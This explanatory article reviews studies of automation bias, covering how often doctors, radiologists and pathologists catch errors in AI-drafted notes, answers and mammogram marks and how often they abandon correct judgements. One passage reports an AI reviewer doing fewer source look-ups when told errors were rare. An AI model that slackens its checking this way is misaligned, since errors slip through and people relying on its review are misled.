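# How reliably experts catch errors when editing AI-generated drafts

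## What does an expert do when editing an AI draft, and how are missed errors counted?

Experts in many professions now start from a draft, meaning text, code or a finding that an AI produced for them to correct and approve. A radiologist might start from a report that lists findings, a family doctor from a note of the last consultation, a programmer from a complete change to a program, and a lawyer from a brief with citations. By approving the draft, which is called the sign-off, the expert takes responsibility for everything in it.

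How well expert editing protects patients, clients and users depends on the catch rate, the share of a draft's errors that the expert corrects before sign-off. A catch rate is specific to one task, one AI system and one way of counting errors, so the same experts could score very differently in two studies even if they were equally careful in both.

### From the draft to the signature

An ambient scribe, for example, is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a language model condenses the text into a note with the usual headings. The doctor then reads, edits and signs the note. Errors can enter at every step before the doctor's review. Speech recognition may get a dose wrong. The language model may describe an examination that never took place, or omit the patient's remark that she stopped taking a drug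 last month.

To catch an error in the draft, the doctor has to read the line, check it against memory, the patient's chart or sometimes the transcript, trust that check over the draft, and correct the line. A doctor who signs the note in the evening may no longer remember which knee hurt. After sign-off, the pharmacist and the next doctor will read the line as a colleague's statement.

Experts usually read the draft quickly. *For the record*, a September 2026 review of AI drafting software, cites simulations in which the software took about a minute to produce a draft from a 15-minute consultation, and clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

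*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) provides one of the fullest counts of errors at each stage of editing, though for an older technology. It covers 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Nuance's speech-recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it. The software's drafts contained 468 clinically significant errors, ones that could plausibly affect a patient's care. There were 41 left after the transcriptionists' corrections and 21 after the doctors' review.

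*For the record* credits this improvement to "human review", which is accurate but obscures how much of the work the transcriptionists did. They removed about 91% of the serious errors, and the doctors removed about half of the remainder. (These are net figures, since an editor can also add errors.) A doctor with an ambient scribe typically has no transcriptionist to correct the draft first. These figures don't show that doctors would catch half the errors in a raw draft, because the errors that reached them in 2016 were ones a transcriptionist had already missed.

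One of the errors left in a signed note was in an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor dictated 5 mg every four hours "PRN", the medical abbreviation for "as needed". The software dropped the abbreviation and neither human reader corrected the omission, so the signed note listed the opioid on a fixed schedule.

### Wrong content and missing content

The oxycodone order is an example of missing content, where the draft leaves out something that belongs in it. Wrong content is a false statement, as when the software in the same study turned Rapamune, a drug for transplant patients, into verapamil, a heart drug. A reader can notice wrong content because it is on the page. To find missing content, the reader must already have an idea of what should be there, because a line can read perfectly well without it, as the oxycodone order does without its "PRN".

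*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (October 2025) evaluated a tool that drafts discharge notes for emergency departments. Auditors checked 50 drafts and found six cases of missing content and one of wrong content, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each edited the draft with the invented splint. Five deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a decent result for wrong content, but it rests on a single error.

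AI reviewers also have trouble noticing missing content. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions.

### Why experts let errors through

Research on this problem began with industrial plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. She drew on earlier vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She doubted the usual remedy, making the operator keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what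 they are. The modern counterpart is rubber-stamping, which means signing off without a check that could have found an error.

Vigilance decay means that experts check drafts less carefully as a session goes on, over months of use, or as errors become rare. After reading forty good drafts, a radiologist may only glance at the forty-first.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways that the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for how the change affects the people who remain. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief without reading it is misusing the tool, and a firm that gives her only four minutes to read it comes close to abuse.

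Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues introduced the term in studies of pilots in simulated flight. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

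The term "omission error" can be confusing because "omission" is used differently in two literatures. In the automation literature, an omission error is a person's failure to act when the system doesn't prompt them. In the literature on clinical notes, an "omission" is usually a gap in a text. Suppose a radiologist would have reported a small lung nodule but leaves it out because the draft doesn't mention it. The draft has missing content, and the radiologist has made an omission error. "Missing content" is the less confusing name for the gap in the text.

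The evidence is mixed on whether blind trust explains all this. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's much-cited 2010 review is one source for the idea that trust in the machine replaces an active search for information. But Skitka's participants, who were students, estimated that their automated aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The experimenters had also told them that their gauges were always accurate, yet the students followed the aid against the gauges on an average of 3.92 of 6 occasions.

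Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "complacency" for a similar reason. In their work on breast screening, software that marked suspicious areas on X-rays led some readers to make extra errors on some cases, and this could happen even when readers openly said they mistrusted the software. They suggest other explanations, such as that sorting through false prompts takes time, or that a reader may start to demand stronger evidence before acting on an area the software left unmarked.

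Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgement towards the first answer seen. For example, a pathologist who would have estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample at 40% sees the AI's figure of 60% and writes 50%. She has examined the sample and thought about it herself, but the draft has still influenced her estimate. Anchoring is therefore harder to fix than inattention, because telling her to look again may not help.

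### Five ways of counting

Computing a catch rate requires knowing which errors the expert missed. Researchers use five kinds of study, which differ mostly in how well they identify those errors.

**Planted errors.** The experimenter puts known errors into a draft and counts how many the reviewer finds. Only this method gives an exact total of the errors to be found. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those an AI makes itself, and Litvak leaves open how his compare with the errors in real papers. The catch rate also depends on how much checking the reviewer does, so it means little unless that is reported too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5) checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups in the source documents, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Those percentages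 do not carry over to human experts.

The same reviewer made about seven fewer look-ups per draft when the experimenters told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true share was 30%. If people behave similarly, an experiment with many errors, whose participants suspect this, will give a higher catch rate than everyday work.

In a paired design, the same expert judges the same case first without the AI and then with it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. This design can reveal wrong reversals, in which an expert drops a correct judgement for a wrong one from the AI. But because the AI always comes second, practice or partial memory of the images can make the AI's effect harder to isolate. The design works best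 for tasks with short answers, since few experts will write a long report twice.

In an **audit**, independent reviewers look for errors in real drafts or signed work, as Zhou and colleagues did. Both the errors and the working conditions are real. Calculating a catch rate requires auditing both drafts and signed work, because drafts show only which errors reached the expert and signed work shows only which errors the expert missed. Auditors also miss errors, so their counts are best read as minimums. In a subset of notes that two of Zhou's annotators checked independently, each overlooked about 22% of the errors the other had marked, though most of the disputed errors were minor.

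**Edit logs** are software records of what the expert changed. They are easy to collect, cover ordinary work, and can show large differences between people. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study from April 2026, reports editing figures supplied by the vendor for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

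None of this measures the share of errors that physicians catch. A physician may have left a note unedited because it had no errors or because they didn't read it. Heavy editing is also ambiguous, because not every edit corrects an error. The May 2026 analysis *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians correcting names and doses, but also turning paragraphs into bullet lists and moving a patient's surgical history under another heading.

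Some researchers survey experts about the errors they find and how they edit. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a July 2026 survey of British general practitioners, included 141 current users of ambient scribes. About 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of their documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth of it or less. Surveys are useful for learning about experts' habits and worries, but nearly useless for measuring catch rates, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed, and the least careful readers may well report the fewest.

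### What the expert would have done alone

The share of errors that experts miss doesn't by itself show that AI drafts cause mistakes. If a planted-error study found that doctors missed 40% of the errors in AI drafts, some of those doctors would have made the same mistakes without a draft. A missed planted error is evidence that the draft did harm only if comparable experts get the point right when they work on the same cases without it.

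In Skitka's experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The difference is the effect of the aid's failure. Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

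In the emergency-department study, the six physicians had also written notes on the same cases by hand. Here, by contrast, 21 of the 36 handwritten notes lacked the same item as the AI's draft. The researchers took this to mean that the items were of low importance. They may be right, but the other 15 notes contained the item, so some physicians evidently thought it worth writing down.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) grades a finding as demonstrated only if the study had an appropriate comparator. A trial without one yields only a "signal".

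The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. If *N* is the number of drafts, *d* the share with a serious error and *c* the catch rate, then

errors left after editing = *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

This count assumes that each faulty draft has one serious error and that the expert adds none while editing. If the expert errs in a share *h* of cases when working alone, *N* cases will contain *N* × *h* errors. Editing AI drafts leaves the same number of errors when *c* = 1 − *h*/*d*.

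In an invented example, an AI writes 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them (5%) contain a serious error. If the expert editing them catches 60% of these errors, 20 remain after sign-off. If the expert catches 30%, 35 remain. An expert who wrote all 1,000 alone, with a serious error in 3% of them, would leave 30. The two methods therefore leave the same number of errors at a catch rate of 40%, and below that rate the expert would leave fewer by writing alone.

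When fewer drafts contain errors, the expert can catch a smaller share of the errors and still break even. If only 4% of the drafts are faulty, the break-even catch rate falls to 25%. But if the expert checks less carefully because errors have become rarer, and the catch rate drops from 40% to 20%, then 32 errors remain where there used to be 30, and the signed work is slightly worse even though the drafts are better.

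A study that compares only error totals can also miss a change in which patients are harmed. Suppose experts leave 30 errors when they edit AI drafts and 30 when they work unaided, but only 10 fall on the same cases. Using the drafts then prevents errors for 20 patients and causes errors for 20 others, whom the expert alone would have treated correctly.

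## How often do experts give up a correct judgement for a wrong one from the AI?

In two paired studies from 2026, one in dermatology and one in lung pathology, experts who were right on their own ended up wrong about 35% of the time when the AI gave a wrong answer. These reversals made up only 2.3% of all decisions in the dermatology study and 0.2% in the lung pathology study, because the AI was seldom wrong on a case that the expert had right.

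### The CORA study

The dermatology figures come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. The AI system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a question. A language model, here the open-weight Llama-4 Scout, then selects an answer and cites the passages it used.

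For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, physicians first answered alone and then saw CORA's answer with its citations. They marked whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own. The invitation to the study didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong. Its errors were the model's own rather than planted.

After seeing CORA's answer, the physicians changed 23 of their 521 correct answers to wrong ones and 110 of their 215 wrong answers to correct ones. Their accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% (521 correct) to 82.6% (608 correct). Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse.

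Physicians changed 23 of their 521 initially correct answers to wrong ones, or 4.4%. But CORA was also right in most of those 521 decisions, so this figure doesn't measure how physicians respond to bad advice. That requires looking only at the decisions in which CORA was wrong.

Chanda and colleagues do this with two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- **Adoption of correct advice** is the share of cases in which the expert switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the expert was wrong and the AI right.
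- **Resistance to wrong advice** is the share of cases in which the expert keeps their own answer, out of those where the expert was right and the AI wrong.

The physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) in which they were right and the AI was wrong, so they scored 64.6% on resistance. The 35% estimate is rough because there were so few decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 49%. They scored 64.3% on adoption, whereas an expert who copied the AI every time would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance.

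The paper reports the counts in the two middle rows of this table, and the other rows follow by subtraction from its totals.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | 736 | 608 | 128 |

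The other six lost answers are in the first row. In these decisions, CORA agreed with the physician's correct answer, but the physician switched to a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues don't explain why. The switches could be slips, or a cited passage may have led the physician to another option. They are not wrong reversals, because the AI's answer was correct. They suggest that physicians change a correct answer to a wrong one about 1.3% of the time without bad advice. That rate is far too low to explain 17 out of 48, even if physicians change their answers more often on harder questions.

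Physicians always answered before seeing CORA's answer, and the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. But if a second look were enough to fix many errors, physicians should have fixed a few of the 44 that CORA shared, and the last row shows they fixed none. This isn't conclusive, because those questions were probably harder, and a physician whose wrong answer matched CORA's had less reason to doubt it.

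### Why the same behaviour can help or harm

The effect of an AI on an expert's accuracy depends on how often each of them is right alone, and on how much their errors overlap. Let *E* be the share of cases that the expert gets right alone, *M* the share that the AI gets right, and *B* the share that both get right. If *a* is the adoption rate and *r* the resistance rate, then

gain in accuracy = (*M* − *B*) × *a* − (*E* − *B*) × (1 − *r*)

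The first term is what the expert gains on cases that only the AI has right. The second is what the expert loses on cases that only the expert has right. (The formula leaves out the rare changes of answer when both were right or both wrong.)

CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, the physicians alone were right in 70.8%, and both were right in 64.3%. CORA was therefore right and the physicians wrong in 23.2% of decisions. The physicians corrected their judgement in 64.3% of these, a gain of 14.9 percentage points. In another 6.5% of decisions, the physicians were right and CORA was wrong. They gave up their correct judgement in 35.4% of these, a loss of 2.3 points. Subtracting this loss and another 0.8 points for the six unexplained changes from the gain gives the observed improvement of 11.8 points.

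Most of that improvement came from working with a system that was right more often than the physicians were, rather than from skill in telling good advice from bad. If an expert follows the AI at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, *a* equals 1 − *r*, and the gain equals that rate multiplied by *M* − *E*. A physician who tossed a coin to decide whether to follow CORA each time it disagreed with her would have gained about 8.4 points on average. The physicians gained more than that.

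The same habits would make experts less accurate if the AI were weaker. In a hypothetical example, the expert is right in 90% of cases, the AI in 80%, and both in 75%. At the adoption and resistance rates from the CORA study, the expert gains 3.2 percentage points by adopting the AI's correct judgements and loses 5.3 by giving up her own, so her accuracy falls by about two points. Real experts might not keep the same habits, since people who often see an AI fail may stop listening to it.

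Experts give up fewer correct judgements when the AI is more accurate, because they see fewer wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues also ran CORA with GPT-5 on a larger set of similar questions, and it answered 93.0% correctly. They did not test how physicians respond to GPT-5's errors, which would be rarer but could also be more convincing.

Physicians with CORA still did worse than CORA alone. They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but ended up wrong on 67 that it had right, including the six unexplained changes. Similarly, according to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

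*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an extreme case, a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the group without access, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without access. Low adoption of good advice would produce this pattern, but the formula fits the trial only loosely because each physician's reasoning was graded on a scale.

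In the CORA study, too, experts gave more wrong answers by refusing good advice (61) than by accepting bad advice (17). The 17 still matter, because in practice such reversals would hurt different patients from those the AI helps.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Citations are supposed to make an AI's answer easier to check. Chanda and colleagues split the two measures by whether the physician had judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

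| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their correct answer when CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 decisions when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. The paper suggests that physicians treated passages about the right disease or drug as evidence for the specific answer.

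The drop from 92% to 34.8% is large, but it is based on 48 decisions, and the confidence intervals are wide (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%), though they don't overlap. A bigger problem is that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more willing both to call a passage supportive and to switch. The study therefore links perceived support to switching, but it can't establish how many of the 15 physicians would have kept their answers if CORA had given no citations.

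The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When only one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions where a citation seemed to support its answer, and in 50 of 75 where none did. If physicians had switched every time they saw apparent support, they would have gained another 28 correct answers and lost another 8. Telling them to distrust answers that seemed well supported would therefore have made them less accurate overall. To do better, they would have needed to recognise which passages actually established the answer, and they had little time for that, since the researchers expected all 16 questions, with their citations, to take 20 to 30 minutes.

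The study made checking easier for the physicians in some respects. The software highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage, no answer had more than five citations, and physicians had to rate every one before moving on, whereas a busy doctor may not open the sources at all. On the other hand, the study hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, which might have made physicians defer even more.

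### An AI that was rarely wrong

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller figure for harm in a trial of PulmoFoundation, an image model that classifies scanned slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each read 658 cases twice, once with the model's prediction and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The tasks included judging whether tissue taken during an operation was malignant and working out where a metastatic tumour had started.

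Pathologists who had been right without the AI model adopted its wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). The model raised the pathologists' accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and cut their median time per case from 95 to 76 seconds.

This figure mostly reflects how rarely the AI was wrong. Its prediction was incorrect in 120 of the 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. All eight pathologists saw the same predictions, so those 120 readings come from 15 cases. The pathologists had been right without the AI in 34 of the 120 readings, and a reversal was possible only in those 34. They switched to the wrong answer in 12 of them, or 35%.

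| | CORA | PulmoFoundation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| Expert right alone when the AI was wrong | 48 of 92 (52%) | 34 of 120 (28%) |
| Wrong reversals among those | 17 of 48 (35%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Wrong reversals among all decisions | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| Correct advice adopted when the expert was wrong alone | 110 of 171 (64%) | 473 of 797 (59%) |

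The match at 35% is probably a coincidence, given the small numbers and the different tasks. Experts can be much worse at resisting wrong suggestions. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

"Reversal" also means slightly different things in the two studies. The CORA physicians changed an answer they had just committed to. The pathologists read each case twice, weeks apart, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier reading of a difficult slide. In another 20 readings, a pathologist who had been right without the AI was wrong with it, even though the AI's prediction was correct. Some of the 12 reversals may reflect the same inconsistency, especially since the 15 cases were hard.

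In 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. This doesn't necessarily show widespread deference, because in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Asking a pathologist to check the AI offered little protection in these cases, whether or not the pathologist was thinking independently.

The AI's 2.3% error rate may not hold in other hospitals. Guo and colleagues also tested the model without pathologists, and in surgical specimens it distinguished primary lung tumours from metastases noticeably less well at two outside hospitals than at the one where they had developed the test. If the AI made ten times as many errors and pathologists responded to them in the same way, they would give up a correct judgement for a wrong one roughly ten times as often.

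Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed automation bias in 2012, when clinicians got computer advice from earlier kinds of decision-support software. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an older study of one computerised diagnostic system, in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. This figure, like the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts, is hard to interpret unless we know how often the computer was wrong and the expert right.

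### Doctors with training in AI

Training might help doctors resist bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

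Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

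Physicians who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for the leading diagnosis.

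These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the unadjusted gap in leading diagnoses would be about 29 points on the faulty cases. The gap was probably wider among physicians who read the recommendations.

But that gap doesn't measure how often physicians gave up a correct judgement, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI. If a physician would have missed a diagnosis on her own, good advice could have corrected her while bad advice left her wrong. Her case would widen the gap even though she never had a correct judgement to give up. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that physicians still made errors after a 20-hour course, but not whether the course helped.

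A small Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), has the kind of comparison that the trial lacks. In 260 voice consultations, 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but a random draw decided whether the doctor could see them.

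When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if not. A good part of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the assistant, so the 17-point difference is a better estimate of its influence than the 55.8%. That difference is very uncertain. It was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in shared errors to a large increase. The study lists the assistant's maker among its authors' affiliations.

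The assistant still helped overall. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because doctors in the unassisted consultations could not look anything up.

### From answering a question to editing a draft

If we treat an AI's answer to a question as a one-line draft, CORA produced 92 faulty drafts, and the physicians corrected 31 of them (34%). The pathologists corrected 26 of 120 (22%). These catch rates are far below the resistance rate of about 65% because resistance counts only the AI errors that the expert would have avoided alone. The catch rate also includes errors that the expert shared with the AI, which experts rarely corrected.

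Editing a draft differs from the task in the CORA study, mostly in ways that make editing look harder. A physician in CORA who did nothing kept her own answer, whereas a doctor who leaves a draft unchanged keeps the AI's text. Reluctance to change an answer would have protected the CORA physicians from wrong advice, and might also explain why they refused some of the good advice. The same reluctance in an editor leaves errors in the draft.

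An editor may also not have formed a judgement before reading the AI's. The CORA physicians chose an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a doctor who opens a finished note reads the AI's version first. If she accepts a wrong dose that she would have got right from memory, the harm is the same as in a wrong reversal, but there is no record of the correct judgement she would have made. The pathology trial is closer to this situation because the pathologists saw the prediction as they read the slide, but they were judging a single finding and knew which one.

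A real draft contains dozens of statements, and the editor has to decide which to check. Content can also be missing from the draft, which a multiple-choice test can't reproduce because the right answer is always among the options. Checking a note also requires remembering or looking up facts about the patient, while medical knowledge is enough to answer an exam question.

In their 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to how demanding it is to verify the computer's output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment from the same year, used a task closer to everyday clinical work. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but correct alerts sharply reduced errors. The researchers had expected interruptions and more complex tasks to increase automation bias, but neither did. They concluded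 that clinicians need to be able to tell when the software is right, and that the methods tried so far to get them to verify its output had achieved little.

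## What do radiologists miss when the AI is wrong?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists wrongly believed a new AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

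| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated only five or six of the 12 misleading cases correctly, and the inexperienced ones managed two or three.

Like the trial among AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, this experiment compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so the gap between the two columns overstates how much the wrong suggestions worsened the readings. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions of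 a category that was too high, which in a clinic would mostly lead to needless follow-up.

It is also unclear how much of this deference is specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians received advice written by humans, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whichever label it had.

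Radiologists may be more likely to correct an AI's errors than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined a system in which a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI as if it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the threshold the researchers set, the AI raised more false alarms than human readers did.

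### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

In the 2023 experiment, the AI gave radiologists an assessment of the whole mammogram. Commercial screening software often outlines suspicious areas instead and scores each one. It can mislead a radiologist by marking healthy tissue as suspicious or by leaving a cancer unmarked.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied both kinds of error with a real product, made by Lunit. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's software marking any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The errors were the software's own, but the researchers had picked cases to include many of them. The software had missed cancer in 14 mammograms, raised a false alarm on 14 without cancer, marked cancer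 correctly in 26 and left the six other cancer-free ones unmarked.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recognised) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the software. If the medians are a fair guide, readers using the AI missed roughly 45% of the cancers they had found on their own. That is somewhat worse than in the CORA and lung pathology studies, where experts gave up 35% of their correct judgements.

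The false alarms had the opposite effect. Specificity, the share of cancer-free mammograms that readers correctly clear, rose from 21% to 39% on these cases, or from three of the 14 to five or six. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests how a wrong mark over healthy tissue could help readers decide that the tissue is healthy. The software had marked three areas on a normal mammogram, but with scores of only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on this image as suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried about the image.

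A simpler explanation would account for both results. If the readers were generally less willing to call something cancer in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, regardless of what the software had marked. The AI could have caused this shift, but so could taking the same test a second time. A group that read the images twice without AI would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

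### Why an unmarked cancer is harder to catch than a false alarm

Still, there are good reasons to expect a missing mark to mislead experienced readers more than a false one. A false mark outlines the area to check, and a reader with 14 years' experience can examine that area and dismiss the mark. The readers seem to have examined the marks, since they spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

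When the software misses a cancer, it leaves the area unmarked, so nothing directs the reader to it. To catch the miss, the reader has to search the whole image as if there were no software, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so an unmarked mammogram is almost always normal. A reader who relaxes when there are no marks will therefore rarely find out that this was a mistake.

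Automation researchers call this an omission error, and it predates today's AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites work on earlier computer-aided detection software, in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues also studied software of that kind in their breast-screening research.

False alarms aren't always so easy to dismiss, though. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists often followed suggested categories that were too high. They had less experience than the British readers, and a category for a whole mammogram doesn't point to a spot that a doubtful reader could check.

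### What eye movements can show

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' fixations, which are pauses of the eyes on one spot. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports these shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the team's abstract reports them for the false alarms.

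In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret the first result as reduced search effort "leading to undetected lesions". That may be right, but the data support it only weakly. The rate of fixations fell by about 6%, while detection fell by almost half. The fixation rate is also an average over the whole image, so it doesn't show whether a reader looked at the tumour. Some readers may never have looked at it, while others may have looked, found it slightly suspicious, and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. A reminder to search the whole breast would help the first group but do little for the second.

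The team also reports that gaze changed only when the software was wrong. This is puzzling, because the readers could not know when it was wrong. If they search less whenever the software finds nothing, their gaze should also change on normal mammograms where it correctly finds nothing. But the test set had only six of those, probably too few to detect such a small difference.

HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* describes a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that they also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient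 search, which it is when the cancer is in one of those areas, but it would make a cancer easier to miss if the software had marked the wrong place.

### How much this matters in ordinary screening

In the test the ten British readers took, the software was wrong almost half the time, so the fall from 71% to 39% is a poor guide to how many extra cancers a screening programme would miss. For a rough estimate, suppose that the software misses one cancer per 1,000 women screened, and that a reader's chance of finding that cancer falls from 71% to 39% when the software doesn't flag it. The programme would then miss about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women.

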